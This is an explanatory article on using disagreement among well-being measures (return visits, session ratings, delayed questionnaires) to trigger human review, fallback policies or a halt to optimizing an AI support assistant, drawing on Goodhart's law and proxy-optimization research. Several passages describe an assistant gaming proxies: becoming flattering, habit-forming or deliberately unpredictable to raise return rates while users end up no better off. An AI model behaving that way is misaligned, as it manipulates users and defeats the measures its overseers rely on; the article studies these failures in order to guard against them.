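# Disagreement among well-being measures as a signal to defer to humans or stop optimizing

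## Well-being measures and the parts of a disagreement trigger

A disagreement trigger is a safety rule for an AI system meant to improve people's well-being. The developer tracks several well-being measures, which are numbers that represent how well someone's life or experience is going. When the measures diverge by more than a set amount, the system calls in a human, acts more cautiously, or stops optimizing. The rationale is that no single number captures well-being, and any one of them can mislead once a developer starts to maximize it. If different measures tend to go wrong in different ways, a gap between them may give early warning.

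Suppose people use an AI assistant for support with everyday problems, such as a quarrel with a sister, a job they are thinking of leaving, or a run of bad nights. Its developer tracks three numbers for each person: how many days a week they return, their rating at the end of each session, and their score on a well-being questionnaire four weeks later. Companies do use numbers like these. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and wants better ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

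### Optimizers, proxies and Goodhart's law

The developer's true goal is that people end up better off for having used the assistant. The developer can't measure this directly, so it optimizes a proxy, a measure that takes the goal's place. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that the proxy is usually a quick one because the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training relies on plentiful signals such as engagement or apparent helpfulness. In the example, a rating arrives minutes after each session, while the questionnaire arrives once, after perhaps twenty sessions, and doesn't show which session helped.

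An optimizer is any process that searches for actions or policies that score high on the given measures. In training, for example, the developer builds a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts human judgments, and adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. Generating many candidate answers and keeping the top-scoring one is also optimization, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that both methods can overshoot. Ordinary product development can overshoot too. *AgentX* (2026) describes software agents that propose changes to a recommender system, write the code and pass it on for live A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions. A team that runs hundreds of these tests and keeps the winners is optimizing hard, even if it never retrains a model.

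The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third answer has in abundance, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Because the model rarely gives the third answer, reward and quality are positively correlated over its normal answers, and average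 quality is 0.743. An optimizer that always picks the highest reward chooses the third answer, and quality drops to 0.4.

Proxy failure means that the proxy rises while the true goal stays flat or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the milder form, in which the goal stays flat. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Optimizing a proxy does not always lead to failure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which the outcome depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can get compared with the goal itself. If very large errors are rarer than very large gains, optimizing the proxy keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

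A proxy can also fail by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a content recommender whose designer cares about four things: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer optimizes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the first two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources, the system can pass through a state where all four are at 5 and the total is 20. The optimizer continues past this state because the proxy can still rise. If zero is the lowest possible value, it ends with the first two at about 7.1, the other two at zero, and a total near 14, lower than at the start. Zhuang and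 Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that when optimization of an incomplete proxy converges, it has pushed every attribute outside the proxy to its minimum.

### What the measures capture

This is the reason to watch more than one number, and it matters which ones. Well-being measures fall into four rough families.

Measures of momentary feeling record how someone feels now or felt very recently. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines many national statistics offices follow, calls this component affect and finds that it is measured most accurately over short recall periods, such as the past 24 hours. The assistant's session rating belongs here, but it also reflects whether people approve of the answer, and people approve of answers that agree with them. Stanford (2026) reported research in which overly agreeable chatbots left people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet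 people preferred those chatbots.

Life evaluation is a person's considered judgment of their life as a whole, or of some part of it such as work. It can differ from their feelings without either being mistaken. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labor, who may be in great pain and extremely happy. They also describe the reverse case, in which someone enjoys an evening of scrolling and snacks while knowing that it does them no good. The OECD adds eudaimonia, the sense that what you do is worthwhile, and recommends measuring all of these components because each has value of its own. The example assistant has no measure of life evaluation, though its developer could easily add one to the four-week questionnaire.

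Measures of choice and use track whether people return, subscribe or follow the advice. These data are easy to collect, and they are harder to dismiss than an idle click on a star rating because people spend time or money on these choices. But they are ambiguous. OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and notes on the same page that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

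Delayed health outcomes come from questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being, completed weeks or months later. They are probably the closest of the four to what the developer of a support assistant wants. But they are slow, and a new job or a bout of flu can hide any effect of the assistant.

The families of measures are related in everyday conditions. The OECD cites evidence that life satisfaction and positive feeling correlate strongly with later physical and mental health. If the measures were unrelated, a gap between them would carry little information. But they can diverge quickly. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies.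 Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. The groups did not differ on a well-being score drawn from a battery of questionnaires. A developer who judged the assistant by whether people acted on its advice would have seen a clear success. The evidence is limited because people reported their own behavior and had only one conversation, but it shows that two measures can disagree when one changes and the other does not.

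### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that the brain produces wanting, the drive to seek or continue something, separately from liking, the pleasure taken in it. Returns and ratings may therefore measure different things, even though people mostly go back to what they enjoy.

The distinction came out of experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human infants do. Researchers expected that removing dopamine, a chemical messenger then widely thought to cause pleasure, would stop this reaction. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when an experimenter put sugar solution into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead,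 rats worked harder for food but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

Robinson and Berridge built their theory of addiction on this result. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to drugs and drug-related cues, and the change can last for years. Wanting grows while liking stays flat or declines. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, but their liking stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They reported that both buttons were worthless but still pressed the cocaine button more.

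The two buttons are a hard case for measuring well-being because choice data would rank the cocaine above the saline, while pleasure ratings would rank them equally. An optimizer that learned from the choices would supply more cocaine. The urge behind those choices is narrower than ordinary desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* separates conscious wanting, which has a definite object ("I desire that"), from a craving triggered by cues. A return visit looks the same in the data whichever one caused it. Product design can exploit the craving in many ways. Rats, for instance, find a cue that predicts a reward half the time more attractive than one that predicts it every time, which suggests that an assistant could raise its return rate by being unpredictable, without people enjoying it more.

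How far this applies to software is less certain. Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory for drugs alone and extended it to gambling and binge eating only after brain-imaging studies found similar responses to cues in some people. The evidence on AI is newer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the same split in a four-week trial of companion-like AI. The case for tracking both numbers does not depend on dopamine, however. Rival theories of addiction put more weight on habit or on relief from distress, and someone who opens an app from habit, or to quiet a worry, also comes back without much pleasure. The gap can also run the other way, since a person whose problem the assistant has solved may rate it highly and never return.

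### The four parts of a trigger

To turn such gaps into a safeguard, a developer has to specify four things: the measures, a disagreement statistic, a threshold and a response.

The choice of measures limits what the trigger can detect. At least one measure should be held out, meaning it is used only for checking and not for training or selection. If the developer trains the assistant on session ratings, the four-week questionnaire can be the held-out measure. However, a trigger that depends on this questionnaire cannot fire in the first four weeks, and a fast optimizer may have changed the assistant substantially by then.

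The disagreement statistic is a single number for how far apart the measures are, once the developer has put them on a common scale. The simplest is the gap between the highest and the lowest. The threshold is the size of gap at which the trigger fires, and the recommender example shows why it cannot be zero. Community well-being in that example falls from the first step, so the measures disagree immediately, but total value rises from 16 to 20 before it starts to drop, and a trigger that fired at the first disagreement would have lost that gain.

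The response is what happens once the trigger fires. In human review, or deferral, a person makes the decision. They might read a sample of sessions, then approve the change, reject it or send it back for revision. Review is especially suited to value conflicts, where every measure is accurate but they track different goods, because someone has to decide how to weigh those goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support for involving people repeatedly. They show that a human who revises the proxy at regular intervals can gain from the optimizer in conditions where a fixed proxy leads to loss. Review is slow, though, and the assistant has to do something in the meantime.

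A fallback policy, a cautious way of acting that the developer fixes in advance, covers that interval. Examples are declining to advise on large personal decisions, or returning to last month's version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. The policy takes effect at once and needs nobody on duty. A halt stops the optimizer but can leave the service running. People keep using the current version, but the developer trains no new one and ships no more changes that won in tests until someone lifts the halt. This stops a bad trend from getting worse but doesn't help people whom the current version already harms, so a halt will often need a fallback policy as well.

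Instead of using a disagreement trigger, the developer could average the measures into one score and optimize that. Suppose the developer tests two changes to the assistant and expresses each effect in standard deviations, a common unit for measures with different scales.

| | Returns | Session rating | Four-week questionnaire | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
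| Change A | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Change B | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.9 |

Changes A and B have the same average score. A improves every measure slightly, while B brings people back more often but leaves them worse off a month later. A trigger with a threshold of 0.5 would allow A and stop B.

Averages have the advantage of always producing a decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, note that a single combined criterion removes the problem of contradictory results, but that a good one takes long research and broad agreement inside a company, and a complicated one can leave experimenters unable to understand their own results. Their rule at Spotify, the audio streaming company, keeps the metrics separate and tests whether at least one success metric has improved and no guardrail metric has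 declined by more than a set margin. An experiment meant to increase music listening might use podcast minutes as a guardrail, to check that the added music is not replacing podcast listening.

A guardrail is similar to a disagreement trigger, but the two miss different problems. The guardrail compares each measure with its own limit, so it catches a change that makes all the measures worse together, which a disagreement trigger would miss because no gap opens between them. The trigger catches a measure that stalls while the others rise sharply, which a guardrail would allow. A developer can use both, and can also optimize an average of the measures while monitoring its components for a gap.

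Whether the trigger is useful depends on three questions. Does disagreement show that a proxy has failed, or does it come just as often from people who got what they needed and left? Where should the threshold be set, if some disagreement accompanies real improvement? And can an optimizer learn to raise return visits, ratings and questionnaire scores together while people end up no better off, so that the measures never disagree?

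## How disagreement between measures is calculated

The example assistant's three measures use different units: days per week, stars out of five, and points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Suppose a new version raises returns by 0.24 days a week and ratings by 0.03 stars, but lowers questionnaire scores by 0.15 points. Comparing these raw numbers is meaningless because their sizes depend on the units. Rescoring the questionnaire from 0 to 1, for example, would turn the 0.15 decline into 0.0015 without any change in users' well-being. The developer first has to put the measures on a common scale, and the choice of scale can greatly change the amount of disagreement calculated from the same data.

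### Common scales

The usual method is to standardize each raw score by subtracting a baseline mean and dividing by a baseline spread, typically the standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do this for AI judges, which are models that score other models' answers. They calculate the mean and spread on data that isn't used for training, the search for high-scoring answers, or the final evaluation. If the baseline included the optimizer's own output, it would rise with the scores.

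When the developer compares changes, the baseline mean cancels and only the spread matters. Suppose the standard deviation across the assistant's earlier versions was 0.1 days for returns, 0.05 stars for ratings and 0.5 points for the questionnaire. The new version's effects are then +2.4, +0.6 and −0.3. If the developer instead uses the spread across individual users, which might be 2 days, 1 star and 20 points, the effects become +0.12, +0.03 and about −0.01. The questionnaire's decline almost vanishes because people's well-being varies for many reasons unrelated to the assistant.

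The spread across versions probably suits a trigger better, since it shows whether a change is large compared with past changes. But it assumes that a typical change in one measure matters as much as a typical change in another. If earlier versions barely affected well-being, a trivial change in questionnaire scores will look large.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, because the units used to measure people's preferences, or the value rival moral theories assign to options, are also arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several solutions. One makes the distance between the best and worst options equal for every theory, but then a single extreme option can rescale all the others. The paper tentatively favors equalizing the variance, partly because this gives each theory equal influence. Equal influence is a debatable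 aim for well-being measures, since some are better than others. If the spread is recalculated for each decision, the method can also rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. A developer should therefore set a fixed baseline from many past versions instead of recalculating it for each batch of candidates.

Instead of standardizing the measures, a developer can calibrate them against a common outcome. For example, trained interviewers might assess 500 users in depth after six months. For each measure, the developer fits a curve that predicts the interview result from the score, then replaces the score with the prediction. Afrin and Shihab suggest isotonic calibration, in which the curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. All the measures are then in the same meaningful unit. However, the interview has to be a good guide to well-being, and the curve has to stay valid once optimization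 starts. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that the curve will stay valid.

Ranking the versions on each measure avoids units, but Afrin and Shihab warn that ranks alone do not justify adding scores across judges. Suppose version P beats version Q by 10 questionnaire points, and Q beats P by 0.01 days of returns. Each version has one first place and one second place, so their rank totals are equal, even though the questionnaire difference is large and the difference in returns is negligible.

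A related worry is that the step from 3 to 4 on a survey's rating scale may not represent the same improvement as the step from 8 to 9. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions about the feelings behind them. To test how much this matters in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the US and UK to place the points of a life-satisfaction scale along a line, at the distances they had in mind when answering. The average was about 0.17 on an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means one step covers the whole scale.

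Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalyzed 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter of the results could change sign under a plausible stretching of the scale, compared with about 60% under any stretching that kept the answers in order. Relative sizes, such as how much income would offset the harm of unemployment, were more sensitive to stretching. A developer choosing a disagreement statistic can therefore trust the direction of a change more than its exact size.

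### Sign conflicts, rank reversals and D

Option B is the new version, and option A is another candidate to compare it with. These options are unrelated to changes A and B in the earlier table. The effects below use the spread across past versions.

| | Returns | Session rating | Four-week questionnaire | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.007 |
| Option B | +2.4 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 | 1.26 |

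The simplest form of disagreement is a sign conflict, where one measure improves and another declines. Of the two options, only B has one. Finding sign conflicts requires agreement on which direction is better for each measure, but not a common scale. Because this method ignores the size of changes, it counts effects of +0.05, +0.02 and −0.05 as a conflict, though they could easily be due to chance. A developer should therefore count a conflict only when both changes are clearly different from zero. The method also finds no conflict in effects of +2.4, +0.6 and +0.1, even though returns rise sharply while well-being barely changes.

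A rank reversal occurs when two measures put the same two options in opposite orders. Returns favor B over A, while ratings and the questionnaire favor A over B. Reversals matter most when the developer has to choose between candidates, because the choice then depends on which measure they follow. With many candidates, the developer can count the reversals. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare a reward model with the language model it will help train. The paper ranks several answers to a prompt by reward and by how likely the language model is to give them. The score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Ten versions of the assistant would make 45 pairs, and if two measures ordered 36 of them the same way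 and 9 oppositely, the score would be 0.6.

The statistic D measures size as well. It is the variance across the measures for a single option:

D = (1/J) × the sum of (rⱼ − m)²

J is the number of measures, rⱼ is the standardized result on measure j, and m is the average of those results. Option B's average is 0.9, and its three results differ from that average by +1.5, −0.3 and −1.2. The squares of these differences are 2.25, 0.09 and 1.44, which add up to 3.78, so D is 3.78 divided by three, or 1.26. Option A's differences are +0.1, −0.1 and 0, so its D is 0.02 divided by three, or about 0.007. The square root of D is easier to interpret. B's measures typically lie about 1.1 standard deviations from their average, and A's about 0.08.

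D depends heavily on the common scale. If the scale were the spread across individual users, option B's D would be about 0.003 instead of 1.26, so a threshold for D can't be interpreted unless the developer also states the scale. D also doesn't change when an error shifts every measure equally.

D also doesn't depend on which measure is high. Effects of −0.6 on returns, +1.2 on ratings and +2.1 on the questionnaire have the same average as option B and the same D of 1.26. This pattern could occur when the assistant has solved people's problems. A developer who records only D can't tell the two cases apart, so the trigger should keep the individual differences and pass them to whoever reviews the case.

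Liu and colleagues combine two statistics to select prompts for human feedback. They measure how well the reward and the language model's log-probability agree in ranking a prompt's answers, then standardize both scores and average the absolute differences between them. They select a prompt only if the rankings agree poorly and the average difference is large. This excludes prompts where the scores differ in size but rank the answers similarly, and prompts where the rankings differ only because the answers are nearly tied.

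### Constant offsets

A constant added to one measure can look like disagreement. Suppose the developer tests option A in winter, when everyone's questionnaire scores are 1.5 standard deviations lower, and compares the results with a summer baseline. A's effects appear to be +1.0, +0.8 and −0.6, and the season alone raises D from 0.007 to about 0.51.

Comparing options measured under the same conditions solves this problem. If half the users get A and half get B in the same winter, the seasonal effect cancels, and B's advantage over A on the three measures is +1.4, −0.2 and −1.2. D for this difference is about 1.15 in any season. It describes disagreement about the choice between A and B rather than about either option alone.

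Scores from different reward models may not be directly comparable. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, so only the difference between the two scores affects training. A model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if several models have different constants, taking the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. It therefore adds a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of penalty so that the variance across its models reflects uncertainty rather than arbitrary offsets.

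A developer can also check for constant offsets between measures afterward. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models and found that the median variance of their scores for the same answer was above 3.81 in every dataset. It then measured the variance of the difference between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, which would be zero if the models differed only by constants.

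Standardizing over all users does not fully solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab show that judges can still have different offsets for particular prompts, and that these offsets add directly to the expected value of D. For example, people who talk to the assistant about bereavement may score low on the questionnaire whichever version they use. The developer can remove this offset by comparing versions within each topic.

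### Levels, changes and trends

Disagreement about levels means the measures give different results for how well someone is doing now. For example, a lonely person may use the assistant every day and score poorly on the questionnaire, but may have done both before the latest version existed. Disagreement about changes means a new version moved the measures apart, which is usually what a developer wants to detect. Disagreement about trends means the measures are moving apart over time.

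Comparing averages and comparing trends can give different answers from the same data. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked with versions of an AI that either sought a relationship with them or avoided one. Averaged over the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale and felt 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. If that sadness counts as a measure of wanting, the averages show no conflict, because liking and wanting both favored the relationship-seeking versions. But the advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth while the sadness increased, so the trends conflict.

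Estimating a trend takes more data than estimating a level, and Kirk and colleagues had only four weekly readings of sadness. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. A trigger based on that trend might have fired partly because the study was ending.

### Individuals and averages

Averages can agree while the measures diverge for every individual. Suppose a version affects four people as follows, on a common scale:

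| | Returns | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | −1 |
| Ben | +2 | −1 |
| Chloe | −1 | +2 |
| Dev | −1 | +2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

D is zero for the averages but 2.25 for each person. Ana and Ben return more and feel worse, while Chloe and Dev return less and feel better. A developer who looked only at the averages would see a modest improvement on both measures.

If the average changes differ between measures, the changes must also differ for at least some individuals. D for the averages cannot exceed the average of the individual Ds, provided that both cover the same people and use the same scale. Individual data therefore show more disagreement, but much of it may be noise. If each of three measures fluctuates independently by one standard deviation from week to week, D for a single person averages about 0.67 even when nothing has changed. Averaging the changes over 1,000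 people before calculating D reduces this to less than 0.001. A practical compromise is to calculate D for groups, such as new users or people who discuss a particular problem, that are large enough to average out the noise.

Kirk and colleagues found that individual trends in liking and wanting the AI rose together in 45.2% of people and fell together in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less. Chance probably explains some of that last group, because each person provided few readings. Comparing randomly assigned groups is a better test, since this noise should affect both groups. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would want the AI more while liking it less.

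### Measures that arrive at different times

The questionnaire's results arrive after a four-week delay, so a developer who updates the assistant every night using that day's ratings will have changed it 28 times before seeing the first results. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people similarly rated the AI after each of about 20 sessions but completed the health questionnaires only before and after the month of sessions.

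Until the delayed results arrive, a trigger can compare only the fast measures, which may agree. If an option raises returns by 2.4 and ratings by 2.2, D for these two measures is 0.01. If the questionnaire a month later shows a change of −0.3, D for all three rises to about 1.5. The early value was correct for the two measures available, but the developer should mark it as incomplete because it does not cover later well-being.

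The measures also have to cover the same period. Ratings collected today describe the current version, but questionnaire results collected today describe every version people used over the past month, so comparing the two could create a false disagreement or hide a real one. To avoid this, the developer can keep a randomly chosen group of users on one version for the full four weeks, then compare how often they return, their ratings and their questionnaire scores with those of a similar group on the old version. This is slower, and people who leave may never complete the questionnaire. About 91% of those who started the trial by Kirk and colleagues stayed to the end, but they were paid to take part, and an ordinary product will probably lose many more. If the people who leave are the ones the assistant failed, the measures may agree only because those people are missing.

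## What agreement and disagreement imply about the true goal

The case for a disagreement trigger depends on three premises. The first is that all the measures have the same target, the true goal. The second is that they all tracked it before optimization began. The third is that their errors are not shared, so whatever pushes one measure away from the goal leaves at least one other still tracking it. If measures that used to agree now diverge, at least one of them has stopped tracking the goal.

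That conclusion needs only the premises that the measures share a target and have tracked it in the past. If two thermometers in the same spot read 18 and 25 degrees, at least one is wrong, whatever caused the error. The premise that errors are separate supports the reverse inference, that the measures will disagree if one fails. If an overly agreeable assistant inflates ratings and questionnaire scores by the same amount, both measures have failed but they still agree. A developer can therefore act on disagreement without assuming that errors are separate, but needs that assumption to be reassured by agreement.

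### Testing the premises

The assumption that the measures share a target is the easiest to doubt. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that a proxy can cover only some of the features that matter, as step count does for health. It can also cover all of them but weigh them wrongly, or track something else that merely correlates with the goal. If returns, ratings and questionnaire scores each cover a different part of well-being, they can diverge while all three remain accurate, and the developer then faces a value conflict rather than a measurement error.

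It is more plausible that the measures tracked the goal before optimization, but they may not keep tracking it once they are optimized. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a measure that correlates positively with the true goal under a base policy, such as the ordinary behavior a designer has in mind. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. When they trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback.

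Two measures that each correlate positively with the goal can also often disagree with each other. If each has a correlation of r with the goal, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 for r = 0.9 but slightly below zero for r = 0.7, so two measures can both track the goal fairly well without tracking each other at all. The argument therefore concerns new disagreement. The developer needs a record of how far the measures usually diverge, because only a gap outside that range suggests that something has changed.

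The developer also can't easily verify that the measures tracked the true goal in the past, because it can't measure that goal directly. In-depth interviews with a few hundred users could provide a check. Agreement among the measures wouldn't show that they had tracked the goal, since they may have shared an error from the start.

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't identify which measure failed. Option B's questionnaire scores fell while its returns and ratings rose, so a majority vote would identify the questionnaire as the faulty measure. But if the assistant has become more habit-forming and flattering, the questionnaire may be the only accurate one.

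The conclusion also does not show that anyone is worse off. When people get what they need and leave, return visits stop tracking the goal. This is not a proxy failure, because return visits have fallen, so a trigger that fires here is a false alarm.

### When every measure rises

Agreement supports a firmer conclusion if the developer can make one assumption about the goal. Suppose that the true goal W is a weighted sum of the three measures:

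W = w₁ × returns + w₂ × rating + w₃ × questionnaire

Suppose also that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Then any change that raises all three measures raises W, and the developer can conclude this without knowing the weights. The change in W is the sum of the changes in the three measures, each multiplied by its weight. None of these products is negative, because every measure has risen and no weight is negative. At least one product is positive, because at least one weight is positive, so the sum is positive.

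If the weights add up to 1, the change in W is a weighted average of the changes in the measures, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Option A therefore raises W by between 0.8 and 1.0. Option B, with effects of +2.4, +0.6 and −0.3, could change W by anywhere from −0.3 to +2.4. The gap between the smallest and largest changes is thus the range of possible effects on the goal when the developer knows nothing about the weights.

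For option B, even the sign of the change in W depends on the weights. Equal weights give an average of +0.9. A developer who sees no value in return visits themselves and mostly trusts the questionnaire might use weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, which give 0.06 − 0.27 = −0.21. Finding the sign doesn't always require exact weights. B raises W whenever the questionnaire has less than two-thirds of the total weight, and lowers it whenever the questionnaire has more than eight-ninths. Between those limits, the sign depends on how the remaining weight is divided between returns and ratings.

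Measures can differ widely and still agree on the direction of a change. Effects of +2.4, +0.6 and +0.1 have a D of about 0.98, not far below option B's 1.26, yet they are an improvement under any positive weights. A trigger based on D might still stop this change.

The proof assumes that no weight is negative, which may not hold, since more return visits may be bad for someone who is becoming dependent on the assistant. If return visits have a weight of −0.2 and the other two measures have weights of 0.6, a change that raises return visits by 1 and the other measures by 0.1 each lowers W by 0.08. The proof also assumes that higher scores reflect real gains in the goods being measured, which is false if the assistant merely persuades people to report higher scores.

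### Goods that nobody measures

The guarantee also fails when the sum leaves out something valuable. Suppose W has a fourth component, time with friends, and each component has a weight of 0.25. A new version of the assistant raises all three measures by 1, but time with friends falls by 5. The change in W is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 − 5) = −0.5. This is a missed failure, because D is zero and the trigger does not fire.

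An optimizer tends to cause losses like the loss of 5 when resources are limited, because optimization pushes omitted attributes to their minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove. Suppose the proxy score is as high as possible, but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources, and spending them on a measured attribute would raise the score, so the score could not have been the highest possible. People's evenings are also a limited resource, and an assistant that scores better with longer conversations may take up an hour they would have spent with friends.

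In the paper's recommender example, ad revenue and engagement quality can rise together throughout optimization, so a trigger that compared only these two measured attributes would never fire.

The same model explains why optimization helps at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as roughly the extra value from putting a little more of the limited resource into it. In the recommender example, the resource limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for the two measured attributes and about 0.07 for the two omitted ones, so shifting resources toward the measured ones increases total value. Once all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and further shifts reduce the total.

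Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising a suitable proxy also raises true value, at least near the starting point, if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the optimizer wastes no resources. Agreement among measures is therefore most trustworthy when they cover what would currently help people most and the optimizer hasn't yet moved far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that proxy gains are real gains if the optimizer leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, but they acknowledge that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

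Neth accepts that optimization minimizes the omitted attributes but questions the explanation of when this does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition called compactness, which means, roughly, that a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either beyond the available resources or worse than any chosen level of value. They prove that, under this condition, optimization can do arbitrarily great harm if an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

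Neth argues that this condition is too weak because attributes often can't fall that low. In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Fully optimizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 units of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail for those goals too.

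Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Under Minimal Balance, every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so fully optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every achievable state that minimizes it is worse than the present. Fully optimizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. For the assistant, Actual Balance would hold if users have some friendships today and no achievable gain elsewhere could make up for losing all of them.

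That seems plausible for many people, but it is a claim about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm would occur. Neth thinks using several proxies can help, but not if they all miss the same important feature.

### Learners that answer only when all hypotheses agree

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar rule, which is to act when every hypothesis agrees and ask otherwise. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes learners that can decline to answer but must be accurate whenever they do answer. One simple version starts with a list of hypotheses. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, the learner gives that answer. If they differ, it declines, receives the true answer, and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

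In one of their examples, the learner has to predict whether a fight will break out in a bar. One unknown patron starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a second unknown patron is there to prevent it. With ten patrons, there are 90 possibilities for who these two are. Each time the learner declines to predict, it can rule out at least one possibility, so it declines at most 89 times.

In another of their examples, the cost of each route through a network is a weighted sum with unknown weights. A learner that guesses the weights from its first trip can keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. If the learner instead tracks which costs its data determine, it will identify the other route's cost as unknown and can try that route.

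The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Suppose careful human reviews have valued two past changes. One raised all three measures by 1 and was worth 1.0, while the other raised only returns by 1 and was worth 0.1. A change that raises ratings and questionnaire scores by 1 each and leaves returns unchanged must be worth 0.9, because every set of weights that fits the reviews gives that value. The reviews don't settle Option B's value, which could be anywhere from −0.03 to +0.78 if no weight is negative. One more review, of a change that raises only ratings, would determine all three weights.

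*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies this idea to translating ordinary questions into a formal language that a computer can use. The system considers every mapping from words to formal terms that fits its training data, and answers only if all of them give the same output. Its answers are provably always correct, because the true mapping is one of those that fit the data, so any output they all share is also the true mapping's output. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, which is relevant to optimization because it also tends to lead to unusual cases. On a standard set of geography questions, the system made no errors and fully translated 59% of them.

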